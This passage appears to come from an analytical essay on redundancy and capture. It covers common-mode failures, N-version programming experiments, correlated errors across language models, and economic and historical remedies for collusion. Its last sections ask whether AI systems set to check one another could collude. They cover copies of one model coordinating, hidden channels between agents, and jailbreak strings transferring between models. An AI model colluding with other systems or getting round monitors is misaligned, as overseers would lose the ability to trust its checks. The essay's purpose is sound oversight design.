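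Engineers often summarise the problem with the beta factor, the probability that when one channel of a system fails, the others fail with it from a common cause. *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) cites a 1981 hardware study by Bourne, Edwards and colleagues, who had some data for factors between 0.07 and 0.4. They considered a two-of-three system whose probability of failure must be at most 0.001. If the components failed independently, each could have a failure probability of 0.018. With a realistic allowance for common causes, that probability has to be below 0.005, so the designer needs components less than a third as likely to fail.

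Littlewood doubts that the factor stays constant as components improve. Better testing may remove the faults peculiar to one channel but leave those that channels share, so shared causes would account for a growing proportion of the remaining failures. He found little hard evidence either way. Attackers could have a similar effect. If an organisation trains each of its signatories to spot deceptive emails, intruders may instead exploit whatever the signatories have in common.

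The most useful measure of resistance to capture is the effective threshold, which is the smallest number of separate compromises needed to capture the whole system, after accounting for shared dependencies. If a payment needs five signatures and one person keeps five of the keys on a laptop, the nominal threshold is five but the effective threshold is one.

### Two cryptocurrency thefts

Ronin is a blockchain built for the online game Axie Infinity. Players moved money to it through a bridge, which held their coins on the Ethereum blockchain while they spent equivalents on Ronin. Withdrawals from the bridge needed signatures from five of nine computers called validators. According to the network's notice, *Community Alert: Ronin Validators Compromised* (2022), an intruder obtained five signatures on 23 March 2022 and withdrew 173,600 ether and 25.5 million coins pegged to the dollar. The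 FBI, which blamed hackers linked to North Korea, put the loss at about $620 million.

Sky Mavis, the company that made the game, ran four of the nine validators, so an intruder who got into its systems needed only one more signature. In November 2021, when heavy traffic was straining the network, the Axie DAO, a separate organisation, had allowed Sky Mavis to sign transactions on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody withdrew the permission, and in March the intruder used it to get the fifth signature.

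The effective threshold was therefore two operators before November (Sky Mavis and any one other) and one afterwards, although the formal threshold remained five of nine. Nobody noticed the theft for six days, until a user complained that he couldn't withdraw his money.

Sky Mavis then raised the threshold from five to eight. An intruder who controlled its four validators would have needed four more, unless other forgotten permissions remained. But any two validators could now stop withdrawals, by the formula for blocking, so Sky Mavis could do so alone.

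The theft from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, was larger, and different people actually held the keys. On 21 February 2025, Bybit's staff were making what looked like a routine transfer from a wallet they kept offline for safety. Three people had to approve it. The FBI put the loss at about $1.5 billion and again blamed North Korea.

All three signers had looked at the transaction through the same website, run by Safe, which makes software for shared wallets. Safe said that the attackers had compromised one of its developers' machines. Sygnia, a security firm that Bybit hired, found that someone had altered the code on Safe's website so that it showed the signers an ordinary transfer but gave them a different transaction to sign, which handed control of the wallet to the attackers. Sygnia found no sign of a break-in at Bybit. The altered code did not affect most of Safe's customers. The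 attackers replaced it with a clean copy about two minutes after the theft.

In the attack on Bybit, three honest people used their own keys to approve a transaction that none of them had seen, so the attackers didn't need to steal any keys. A second person adds protection only by checking something that the first person's mistake has not corrupted. At least one signer therefore needed to decode the transaction on a separate device, with software from another supplier. This check is hard because the signing devices for multi-signature wallets often display a complicated transaction as a string of code.

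### Twenty-seven programs

An auditor checking for shared suppliers, passwords and permissions might have found the weaknesses at Ronin and Bybit. But components can fail together even when they share no suppliers, passwords or permissions. The clearest evidence comes from N-version programming, in which separate teams write versions of the same program, a computer runs all the versions, and the system uses the output that most of them produce. Its supporters expected the versions to fail independently.

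Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested this expectation. They asked 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, to each write a program for a simplified anti-missile system. The program reads radar echoes and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a shared set could have removed the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of another program that had already been through several million tests.

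The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1 per cent of the inputs. But they failed together much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Given their individual failure rates, two or more independent programs would be expected to fail on about 127 of the million inputs, and the actual number was 1,255. Three or more failed on 704 inputs, when the expected number was less than one, and eight failed at once on two of the inputs.

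The shared mistakes came from the students' understanding of the problem. To decide whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can calculate the angle they form at one of the points. The points are in line if the angle is 180 degrees or zero, but more than one student forgot one of these cases. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in pure mathematics but gives wrong results in borderline cases on a computer with limited precision. In a preliminary analysis, about half of the faults occurred in two or more programs, and each of these shared faults appeared in programs from both universities.

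Voting still helped a great deal. On average, a single program failed on about 700 inputs in a million, and a two-of-three system built from these programs failed on about 40. If the programs had failed independently, the figure would have been about one. In *Modelling software design diversity* (2001), Littlewood, Popov and Strigini stress the improvement from voting, which people citing the experiment against the method often leave out. They also point out that the improvement is an average. Some two-of-three systems were considerably less reliable than some single programs, so a designer who gets three versions cannot be sure of gaining anything.

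### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a pioneer of N-version programming, and three of his former students criticized the experiment for years. Knight and Leveson quoted and answered their objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990). The critics said the programming had been casual, the students had tested too little, the problem was too small to allow different solutions, and a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. They also said their own experiments had produced different results.

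Knight and Leveson replied that they had followed the method Avizienis had published, and that their programs failed less often than those in the earlier UCLA experiments for which failure rates existed. The main UCLA study that the critics relied on had counted identical faults but had not measured how often programs failed on the same input, so it could not test whether programs failed independently. Faults that look different can still make programs fail on the same input, as many did in the 1986 programs.

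The argument about scale was weaker than it looked. The UCLA specification was 64 pages long and the 1986 experiment's was six, but the UCLA program written in Pascal, the language used in 1986, had only 1,288 lines. Knight and Leveson called both problems small by industrial standards. They also argued that the UCLA specification left programmers less freedom because it prescribed algorithms and data structures.

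A separate experiment provides better evidence than either side's arguments about method. Under NASA's leadership, four universities produced twenty programs from one specification, using a process close to the one the critics recommended, and one of the critics, John Kelly, took part. Eckhardt and colleagues report the results in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. According to Knight and Leveson, the experiment led to the same conclusion about independence. The experiment also confirmed that voting is useful, since the average failure rate fell from 0.006 for one program to 0.0002 for three.

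Independence failed in both experiments that tested it properly. Students wrote all of these programs, so it is much less clear how much dependence to expect in a large industrial project. In *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, Cai, Lyu and Vouk still described the correlation of faults as a matter of debate, and Lyu had been one of the original critics. Aircraft makers disagreed too. Airbus used different software versions in the A320's flight controls. Boeing decided against this for the 777 because keeping the teams apart would have restricted conversations between software and systems engineers that help catch mistakes in the requirements.

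One of the critics' objections matters more for capture than it did for reliability. Joseph, a former student of Avizienis, argued that a voting system gives a wrong result only if several versions make similar errors, whereas Knight and Leveson counted a failure whenever a majority was wrong in any way. Knight and Leveson replied that a system producing no result has also failed. That is true for an aircraft that has to keep flying. But if three machines vote on a payment and each gives a different wrong answer, no two agree and the payment isn't made. An attacker who wants to seize the system, rather than just block it, therefore needs matching errors.

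### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained why programs fail together even if their programmers never communicate. Some inputs are harder than others, and the hard ones tend to be hard for every programmer.

Suppose that half the inputs to a program are easy and no programmer gets them wrong, while the other half are hard and a program fails on each of them with a probability of 0.2. Over all inputs, a program then fails with a probability of 0.1. If two programs failed independently, both would fail on a randomly chosen input with a probability of 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01. The real figure is

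½ × 0.2 × 0.2 + ½ × 0 × 0 = 0.02.

The two programs fail independently on any particular hard input. But only hard inputs cause failures, so someone who doesn't know the input can infer that it is hard when the first program fails. The second program's chance of failing is then 0.2, twice its average.

For two versions, the general rule is that

probability that both fail = (average failure rate)² + variance of the failure rate across inputs.

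In the example, the squared average and the variance are both 0.01. Variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. That hardly ever happens, so programs written separately by the same kind of process rarely fail independently.

Two versions can fail together far more often than independence would predict when the difficulty is concentrated in a few rare inputs. Littlewood and colleagues give an invented example in which 99 per cent of demands are easy for every version. A single version fails with a probability of 0.0058, and two fail together with a probability of 0.0037. If the failures were independent, the joint probability would be 0.000034, about a hundred times lower.

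Voting can even do harm if some inputs defeat most programmers. Suppose that a sixth of the inputs each defeat 60 per cent of programs and the rest defeat none. A single program fails with a probability of 0.1. On the hard inputs, a majority of three programs fails with a probability of

3 × 0.6² × 0.4 + 0.6³ = 0.648,

which comes to 0.108 over all inputs. Adding more programs makes this worse, because a larger majority is more and more likely to be wrong whenever the usual answer is wrong.

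Hardware has a similar problem, which Littlewood illustrates with an emergency cooling system that has two pumps of the same type and needs only one. If the first pump doesn't start, conditions are probably bad for all such pumps, so the second is also less likely to start. In the extreme case, one environment in ten stops every pump of this type and the rest stop none. The second pump then adds nothing, and the system fails with a probability of 0.1, rather than the 0.01 expected if the pumps failed independently.

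The same reasoning applies to people, with methods of attack in place of inputs. Most officials would probably refuse a crude bribe from a stranger, but many would find it hard to resist a threat to their children. If one member of a committee has given way, the attacker has probably found a method that works on people in that position, and the other members are more vulnerable than their records suggest.

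Attackers also choose their inputs, whereas Eckhardt and Lee assume that inputs arrive at random, as they might in ordinary use. In the first example, an attacker can skip the easy half of the inputs, so that each program fails with a probability of 0.2 and both fail with a probability of 0.04. Programs also tend to fail again on the same input, so an attacker who finds one that defeats two of three versions can reuse it until someone repairs one of them. Failure rates from normal operation may therefore be a very poor guide to how well a voting system withstands an attacker.

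### Making components differ on purpose

Littlewood and Miller's *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989) describes a way to reduce coincident failures, at least in theory. Eckhardt and Lee had assumed that every version comes from the same pool of programmers and methods. If designers require teams to use different methods, what is hard for one team may be easy for another.

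In the example with two halves, suppose that method A produces programs that fail with a probability of 0.2 on the first half of the inputs and never on the second. Method B does the reverse. Each program still fails with a probability of 0.1 overall, but the two never fail together. With a less perfect contrast, programs from method B might fail with a probability of 0.05 on the first half and 0.15 on the second. The two then fail together with a probability of

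½ × 0.2 × 0.05 + ½ × 0 × 0.15 = 0.005,

which is still half the figure for independence.

When two programs are developed by different methods, a covariance replaces the variance in Eckhardt and Lee's rule. It measures whether the same inputs tend to cause failures under both methods. The covariance can be negative, in which case the two programs fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. Madison similarly argued that two legislative chambers are less likely to join in a harmful scheme the more they differ.

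There is little practical evidence for such a strong effect. Littlewood and colleagues report that Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation for Knight and Leveson's programs. They found a negative one in data from another experiment, but that case was rather contrived, and the calculation needed 13 programs from one method and 29 from the other, more than any real project has. Littlewood and colleagues see no way at present to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real application. The model does support a more modest claim. If two methods are equally good on average but are weak on different things, a system that needs only one working version will do better with one version from each method than with two from the same method.

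Even that claim does not carry over to every voting rule. Take twenty equally likely inputs, and three programs that each fail on two of them:

| Input | Program A | Program B | Program C | Two-of-three vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fails | Works | Fails | Fails |
| 2 | Fails | Fails | Works | Fails |
| 3 | Works | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| 4 to 20 | Works | Works | Works | Works |

Each program fails on 10 per cent of the inputs, but the vote fails on 15 per cent. Three identical copies of program A would fail on only 10 per cent. Littlewood and colleagues note that such cases exist, and also that a very different second method may be so much worse than the first that using it lowers overall reliability, despite the benefit of the difference.

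A cheaper remedy is to run identical copies in slightly different circumstances. Tandem sold computers in which two copies of the same software ran loosely in step, so their internal states were rarely identical. In field records, this arrangement alone tolerated 82 per cent of software failures. Ammann and Knight took inputs that had made programs from the 1986 experiment fail, changed them slightly and tried again. Depending on the fault, the programs failed again between 0 and 99 per cent of the time. The method works well against accidents that depend on rare timing, but it is probably much weaker against an attacker, who can look for an input that works despite small changes.

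A designer has to measure how far components fail together, which takes many tests. Under the usual statistical rule, a system must handle about 4,600 demands in a row without a failure to show, with 99 per cent confidence, that it fails on no more than one in a thousand. British engineers ran a test ten times that size on the software that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor. But nobody can run 4,600 realistic attempts to corrupt a central bank's board, so for institutions, and for most machine systems under attack, the practical alternative is to look for shared causes one at a time. Knight and Leveson pointed out that hardware designers already do this systematically, and suggested that software might need an equivalent.

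### Language models that make the same mistakes

Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) observes that N versions of a program used to cost about N times as much as one, and that people have begun experimenting with the method again because language models make programs cheap to write. Language models can also be components themselves, for example as several reviewers that must all approve an action. In both uses, the benefit depends on whether different models make different mistakes.

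There are reasons to expect that models from different suppliers don't fail independently. *AI in Government* (prue, 2025), a LessWrong post, points out that the leading models have similar architectures, learn from overlapping internet text, and mostly run on one company's chips. A flaw in any of these could affect several suppliers' models at once. The post has no data on how often this happens.

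*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues, 2025) measured how strongly errors were correlated across more than 350 models, using two public leaderboards and a task in which models screened job applicants. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Each question had four options, so models picking at random among the three wrong ones would have matched a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their companies and architectures differed.

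Suppose two models vote on such questions, and each is wrong on 20 per cent of them, independently. Both would then be wrong on 4 per cent. If their wrong answers matched in a third of those cases, they would agree on a false answer to 1.3 per cent of all questions. If they matched in 60 per cent, the figure would be 2.4 per cent. The real figure would be higher if the models also tended to be wrong on the same questions, as Eckhardt and Lee's argument suggests.

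Some of this agreement may be on correct answers that were marked wrong. In *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema and colleagues estimated that 6.5 per cent of the questions in the widely used test behind that leaderboard contain a mistake. If the official answer is wrong, two models that both give the right one are counted as making the same error. This affects the best models most, because they make fewer real errors. It probably explains part of the finding about accurate models, though Kim and colleagues also found correlated errors in job screening.

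Accurate models also agree often just because they are usually right. Goel, Strüber, Auzina and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore built a measure of similarity that subtracts the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. A simplified version works like this. Two independent models that are each right 90 per cent of the time would both be right on 81 per cent of questions and both wrong on 1 per cent, which makes 82 per cent in all. If they are actually right or wrong together on 91 per cent, the score is

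(0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5,

halfway between independence and making their errors on exactly the same questions. The full measure also takes account of which answers the models choose and how confident they are. In a comparison of 130 models, more capable models had more similar errors. Goel and colleagues found too that models used as judges gave higher marks to models resembling themselves.

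A reviewer from the same family as the model it reviews is therefore a poor second component. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, recommends that the process proposing an action never be the only one to approve and audit it. The results on similarity suggest that the second process should also not be built on a similar model, since it may miss the same things. Human reviewers, or ordinary programs that enforce fixed limits, are less likely to fail on the same inputs as the model.

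Both studies measured honest mistakes, in models released by the first half of 2025. Attacks may carry over from one model to another at quite different rates. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou and colleagues used openly available models to construct strings of text that made those models answer harmful requests. On two other models, both now old, the same strings worked for about two thirds of the requests (Google's PaLM 2) and about 2 per cent (Anthropic's Claude 2). A committee that included Claude 2 would have resisted that attack well if every member had to consent, but badly if any majority was enough.

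### When extra guards weaken security

The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards at nuclear plants and weapons stores could make them less secure. More guards had seemed the natural way to protect these sites after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Sagan was partly concerned with ordinary common-mode failures, but he mainly argued that people, unlike mechanical parts, change their behaviour when they know a backup exists.

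Guards who expect colleagues to notice an intruder may watch less carefully. Suppose that a guard working alone would stop an intruder with a probability of 0.9. Two guards who stayed equally alert and failed independently would stop one with a probability of 0.99. If each relaxes until the probability is 0.65, the pair manages only

1 − 0.35² = 0.88,

which is worse than one guard. In this example a second guard helps only if each of them stays above 0.68.

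Something like this happened at the Y-12 complex in Tennessee, which stores highly enriched uranium. In July 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters cut through its fences and reached the outside of the storage building, despite sensors, cameras and armed guards. According to the Department of Energy's inspector general, guards who heard the protesters hammering on the wall took it for maintenance work. Some cameras were out of order and staff had grown used to false alarms, faults that were easier to tolerate because the site had other layers of protection.

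Managers may also take more risks because they trust the backup. The joints in the space shuttle *Challenger*'s booster rockets each had two rubber seals, and some of the people deciding whether to launch in January 1986 were reassured by the second. The cold that morning stiffened both seals, hot gas escaped through a joint, and the shuttle broke apart, killing seven people.

Sagan also warned about insiders. Every additional guard is one more person with a weapon and knowledge of the site. If one recruit in a hundred would help an attacker, a single guard has a 0.01 probability of being such a person, and a force of twenty has a 0.18 probability of including at least one. Two bodyguards of India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, killed her in October 1984. When any one guard can do the damage, adding guards increases the insider risk, just as adding spare components does in a system with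 a threshold of one.

Sagan identifies ways that adding guards can backfire, but he does not show that it usually does. Cases chosen because security failed cannot be used to estimate how often this happens. Knight and Leveson's programs were much more reliable in groups of three than alone, despite their shared faults, though programs cannot become complacent or disloyal as guards can. A comparable arrangement for guards would give each one a specific duty that nobody else will perform and require two people for any access to the material. If one recruit in a hundred is dishonest, the probability that a force of twenty contains two or more dishonest guards is only 0.017. This assumes that dishonest recruits arrive independently and that no dishonest guard persuades an honest one to join in.

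## Collusion between components

The fourth premise fails if a dishonest guard persuades an honest one to join in. The two guards are then colluding, which means that they cooperate against the system's purpose when they are supposed to check each other.

From outside, collusion can look like bribery by an outsider or a common-mode failure. Suppose three inspectors approve an unsafe bridge. The builder may have bribed each of them. They may all have relied in good faith on the same faulty table of steel strengths. Or they may have agreed to sign whatever a colleague has signed, so that each needs to inspect only one bridge in three. If each inspector had to decide without knowing what the other two would do, they could not carry out this agreement, but the bribes and the faulty table would still have their effect.

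The three problems also need different remedies. Higher salaries may protect against bribes, and using separate tables may protect against the shared error, but well-paid inspectors with different tables can still agree to save themselves work. The problems can also occur together. A builder may bribe one inspector and leave him to recruit the others, and a political party that unites the branches of a government gets their members to cooperate openly.

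Collusion can be explicit or tacit. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, describe explicit colluders as communicating, through secret meetings, written agreements or other means, and tacit colluders as watching and matching each other's moves. Two petrol stations on opposite sides of a road can keep prices high for years without communicating if each has learned that the other will match any price cut. Two agencies can likewise stop overruling each other if each has learned that the other will retaliate.

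A ban on communication does not prevent tacit collusion. In a 2020 simulation by Calvano and colleagues, cited by Idowu and colleagues, simple learning programs competing on price learned to keep prices above the competitive level without exchanging messages or being programmed to collude. The usual remedy is to limit what the parties can see of each other. When the European Commission found container shipping lines signalling future price rises through public announcements, it made them stop publishing non-binding price intentions.

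### Side deals between supervisor and supervised

The economist Jean Tirole gave the standard account of collusion inside an organisation in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985). He studied a hierarchy with three levels, such as an owner, a supervisor and a worker. In his main example, the worker makes parts, some of them faulty, and the owner sees only that the parts arrive. An engineer inspects a sample and reports how many faults it contains, but he can report fewer than he found.

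If the owner can see every payment, she can easily get the truth. She pays the engineer a fixed salary, which gives him no reason to lie, and reduces the worker's pay for every fault the engineer reports. Now suppose the worker can do the engineer favours that the owner never sees. If the engineer has found four faults and each reported fault costs the worker 5, an honest report will cost the worker 20, whereas the engineer loses nothing by reporting no faults. Both are better off if the engineer hides the faults in return for a favour that costs the worker less than 20 and is worth something to the engineer. The owner then pays for an inspection and learns nothing from it. Tirole concluded that in this extreme case she would do better not to hire a supervisor at all.

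He thought supervisors could be useful in some cases. If the owner later sees something related to quality, such as how many parts customers return, she can tie the engineer's pay to it, giving the engineer a reason to be strict.

Members of a hidden coalition seldom repay each other's favours in cash. As evidence that such coalitions exist, Tirole cited the sociologist Michel Crozier, who studied a public accounting agency in Paris and the French tobacco monopoly. Crozier found it very hard to get information from foremen about their shops, because they mostly sided with their workers. He also found that engineers protected the privileges of the maintenance staff. These findings show that supervisors withhold information, but they are weaker evidence that supervisors trade favours, because a foreman may cover for people he likes and get nothing in return.

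The worker can also pay the supervisor not to monitor him. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, added such deals to Tirole's model and found that the employer can ignore them if monitoring is likely to produce information cheaply. When inspection is slow and expensive, a supervisor gains more by skipping it, and he leaves no false report for anyone to discover.

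Side deals are easier in a long relationship, because a favour done today can be returned next year. Tirole saw this as a reason organisations hire outside consultants and some governments regularly move civil servants between posts. The drawback is that supervisors leave just as they are getting to know the work.

Another response is to give the supervisor less to decide. In *The Internal Organization of Government*, Tirole (1993) gave the example of an official who buys goods for the state. An official who can weigh price against reliability, speed and reputation can favour a friend and justify the choice on quality. A rule that gives priority to price removes most of that freedom, but also much of the good an honest buyer could do with it. Tirole saw this distrust of officials as the central feature of a bureaucracy.

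Splitting a regulator can also make private deals less efficient, but only if the parts do not settle matters between themselves. In one case Tirole analysed, a public company answers to a lenient ministry that wants its industry to grow, and a strict finance ministry takes over if the company runs short of money. The prospect of answering to the finance ministry gives the company's managers a reason to control costs. But if, after an overrun, the two ministries strike a bargain that demands nothing from the company, the managers have no reason to fear the finance ministry. Two ministries then do no better than one, unless each knows things the other doesn't or something else makes bargaining difficult. This can happen without corruption, because the ministries may see their bargain as good coordination.

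### Paying the first to report

Collusion needs its members to stay silent, so a designer can try to buy one of them. Suppose that *n* colluders share a gain *G* equally, and that the first to report the others receives a reward *R* while the rest get nothing. A member who expects the others to stay silent gets *G*/*n* by doing the same and *R* by reporting. Collusion is therefore unstable when

*R* > *G*/*n*.

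If the colluders share a gain of 90, a reward above 30 is enough to break up a group of three, and a reward above 10 is enough to break up a group of nine. This holds even if they divide the gain unequally, because at least one of the nine must get 10 or less, and the designer needs to tempt only that one. To withstand a reward of 40, a group needs enough to give every member at least 40, which is 120 for three members and 360 for nine, while the designer pays only one reward.

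The model needs somebody outside the collusion to pay the reward. If the anti-corruption office belongs to the group, a report goes to the people it accuses. This makes the method hardest to use where capture is most advanced.

The members must also care mainly about their own gain. A member who is loyal to the others or shares their cause may refuse any reward, and one who fears revenge will want a larger one. If a member of the group of three would lose his career by reporting, and the career is worth 100 to him, the reward has to exceed 130.

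Whoever pays the reward must also be able to tell true reports from false ones. If investigators believe and pay for only half of all true reports, the reward has to be twice as large. If they also believe false reports, a member of an honest committee can earn the reward by inventing a conspiracy.

If the collusion is repeated, the reward for reporting it must be larger still. Suppose each of the three members receives 30 every year for staying silent and values next year's money at nine-tenths of this year's. Silence is then worth 30 + 27 + 24.3 + …, or 300 in all, to each member, so a single reward of 31 will not tempt any of them to report.

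A generous reward can also attract fraud. Three friends might stage a conspiracy, have one of them report it, and share the money. The payer can prevent this by funding the reward with the others' fines. If the reporter gets 40 and the other two pay 20 each, the group gains nothing by staging a conspiracy, but each member of a real one still does better by reporting it.

### Cartels that confess

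Competition authorities have used a version of this idea for decades against cartels, groups of firms that agree to fix prices or divide up customers. Under a leniency programme, the first member to confess and supply evidence escapes punishment. The United States has guaranteed this leniency since 1993. Before then, prosecutors decided each case at their discretion, and about one firm a year applied. The rate then rose to more than one a month.

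Immunity is not quite a reward, because the firm that confesses gives up its share of the gain and merely avoids a fine. Whether this is attractive depends on what the firm expects the others to do. Take the group of three again, with a fine of 50 for every member except the one that confesses. A firm that confesses ends up with 0. If it stays silent, it gets 30 when nobody else confesses and loses 50 when somebody does. Let *q* be the probability that somebody does. Confessing is better when

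30(1 − *q*) − 50*q* < 0,

which means when *q* is above 0.375. With nine members the share is only 10, and *q* needs to be only about 0.17. There are also more people to worry about. In the group of nine, each of the other eight needs only a 2 per cent chance of confessing to push *q* that high, whereas in the group of three each of the other two needs a chance of about 21 per cent. A large cartel can therefore collapse from slight suspicion. But if the members trust one another completely, immunity alone gives none of them a reason to confess, and a reward above *G*/*n* still would.

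In 2016 the European Commission fined a group of truck manufacturers 2.93 billion euros. According to Idowu and colleagues, MAN had revealed the cartel and so avoided a fine of about 1.2 billion euros. Volvo/Renault, Daimler and Iveco received reduced fines in return for cooperating. However, the cartel had lasted fourteen years, and Europe had offered leniency for nearly all of that time.

Authorities see only the cartels they catch, so the effect of leniency is hard to measure. In *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (2009), Nathan Miller examined twenty years of American cases. He found that the number of cartels discovered rose around the time of the 1993 leniency reform and then fell below its earlier level. He took this to mean that the programme first exposed existing cartels and then discouraged new ones. The fall could also mean that cartels got better at hiding, though that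 wouldn't explain the rise.

Researchers can see every cartel in a laboratory experiment. Maria Bigoni and colleagues ran one for *Fines, Leniency, and Rewards in Antitrust* (2012), in which participants played firms setting prices. Leniency reduced the number of cartels that formed but made the remaining ones more stable. When the first member to report received a reward as well as immunity, prices fell to the competitive level. This fits the model well, since a reward works even on members who trust one another. The participants didn't risk their careers or friendships, though, so real conspirators would probably want a larger reward.

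### Drawing lots in Venice

People find it hard to collude if they don't know who will make the decision. From 1268 until the republic fell in 1797, Venice used this principle to elect its doge, who was head of state for life. The procedure started with the Great Council, the assembly of the city's nobles, and alternated lots with votes:

| Step | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lot | 30 members of the Great Council |
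| 2 | Lot | 9 of the 30 remain |
| 3 | Vote | The 9 name 40 people, each with at least 7 votes |
| 4 | Lot | 12 of the 40 remain |
| 5 | Vote | The 12 name 25, each with at least 9 votes |
| 6 | Lot | 9 of the 25 remain |
| 7 | Vote | The 9 name 45, each with at least 7 votes |
| 8 | Lot | 11 of the 45 remain |
| 9 | Vote | The 11 name 41, each with at least 9 votes |
| 10 | Vote | The 41 elect the doge with at least 25 votes |

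Suppose the council has 1,000 members. If everyone knew in advance which nine would vote first, a rich family could control them by bribing seven people. Because the nine are drawn by lot, the family has to bribe people who will probably never vote. Even if it bribes 100 members, the chance that it controls seven or more of the nine is about three in a million. In about 5 per cent of draws, it would hold the three votes needed to block a name.

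The lots also limit large factions' power. If two factions divide the council 60 to 40, the larger one gets seven or more of the first nine places about 23 per cent of the time and the smaller one about 2.5 per cent of the time. In the other three-quarters of cases, neither has the seven places it needs to name anyone alone, so they have to compromise. The next lot then weakens any bargain they make, because if the nine share out the 40 places among their friends, each friend has only a 30 per cent chance of remaining after the draw.

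This protection disappears once a faction controls one of the committees. If it holds seven of the first nine places, it can fill all 40 places with allies, so anyone then drawn by lot will be an ally.

Miranda Mowbray and Dieter Gollmann, two computer security researchers, analysed the procedure in *Electing the Doge of Venice* (2007). They found that it gave minorities some chance while making popular candidates more likely to win, and that it offered some resistance to the corruption of voters. A much simpler procedure would have had very similar properties. They suggested that some of the complexity was a kind of theatre that showed the public the republic took corruption seriously. They also thought the underlying principle might help computer scientists, who need ways for a network of machines to choose a leader.

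Venice's system for electing the doge depended on honest lots, so a young boy drew the balls. The system lasted more than five centuries, but that is only modest evidence that it worked, because councils and a strict oath also restricted the doge after his election. It also didn't keep out everyone with ambitions. Marino Faliero, elected in 1354, plotted the next year to make himself prince, and the republic executed him.

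### Can designers keep AI systems from colluding?

If people want several AI systems to check one another's work, they need to know whether the systems would collude. Drexler (2025), in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, restates an argument that the engineer Eric Drexler had made earlier at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. It concerns systems that answer questions and may be far more capable than people. He lists conditions that help collusion and their opposites, which hinder it:

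| Collusion is easier when | Collusion is harder when |
|---|---|
| It has to include only a few systems | It has to include many systems |
| It works even if some refuse to join | It fails unless everyone joins |
| The systems have similar histories and aims | The systems have different histories and opposed aims |
| Any two can communicate | Information passes only through limited channels |
| They decide repeatedly and see each other's actions | Each decides once and sees little of the others |
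| All of them know these circumstances | They lack shared knowledge of the circumstances |

Designers can choose the conditions on the right, and Drexler argues that they often have ordinary reasons to do so. Plans improve when several different systems compete to propose them. A variety of critics will find more mistakes, and any one critic might expose a deception. Limited communication keeps a large system manageable, and a model that treats each problem afresh gives more consistent results. He concludes that designers can readily prevent collusion among such systems, and that people could therefore get trustworthy answers from systems they do not trust individually.

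Adding components makes collusion harder only if the collusion needs most of them. If each component has a 0.3 probability of being willing to collude, independently of the others, the probability that all three components in a three-component design are willing is 0.027. With nine components, the probability that enough are willing is 0.54 if any three are sufficient, and about 0.00002 if all nine are needed.

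The main objection is that if twenty very intelligent systems would all get more of what they want by cooperating than by exposing one another, it seems rash to count on them not finding a way, since they may think of methods the designers did not foresee. The objection is strongest for copies of one model, because each copy can predict what the others will do by working out what it would do itself. If the copies all want the same outcome, none of them has a reason to defect, and a reward for reporting gives no incentive to a system that cares only about an outcome the report would prevent.

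Drexler accepts much of this about copies and would often count several of them as a single source of information, which makes them one component when counting toward a threshold. He proposes using systems that are not copies of each other, in opposed roles such as designer and tester, and controlling what passes between them. Even copies cannot coordinate on facts that only one of them has. Operators can also run a copy offline through many versions of the same situation, so a system that plans to deceive cannot be sure which occasion is real.

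He also argues that anyone who claims AI systems will inevitably collude is making a claim about every possible design, so one design that prevents collusion would refute it. Showing that a different design fails would not rescue the claim. This is correct, but an engineer can't use the argument to determine whether her own design prevents collusion.

Preventing collusion therefore depends largely on whether the available models differ enough and whether designers can close the channels between them. Models from different companies make similar errors. This does not show that they have similar aims, but it does suggest that they vary less than the number of suppliers implies. Designers can easily miss channels. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) proposes counting any resource that one agent can write to and another can read as a connection between them, even if nobody intended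 it for messages.

Some models assume the fourth premise. The blog post *“Redundant” AI Alignment* estimates how well a group of AIs could restrain one that got out of control. Under assumptions that the post presents as rough guesses, the probability of catastrophe is very likely below 0.15 with ten AIs and below 0.01 with 200, as long as their abilities have not diverged much. The post acknowledges that its calculation leaves out the possibility that several errant AIs hide their intentions and help one another. That possibility could matter more than whether there are ten AIs or 200.

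### Human remedies for machine colluders

Idowu and colleagues sort the measures people use against collusion into five groups and look for a machine version of each.

| Measure for people | Version for AI systems | A difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Fines and bans | Lower scores in training; loss of tools or access | A developer can relaunch a banned system with small changes |
| Leniency and rewards for whistleblowers | Immunity or a bounty for the first system to report | Systems may file false reports, or reports nobody can check |
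| Audits and statistical screening | Full records of messages and actions; random audits | Systems with similar training may behave alike without coordinating |
| Sealed bids and new competitors | One-off decisions, limited channels, a mixture of models | The same limits obstruct useful cooperation |
| Staff rotation and independent overseers | Changing model versions and partners; a separate oversight team | People cannot review millions of interactions a day |

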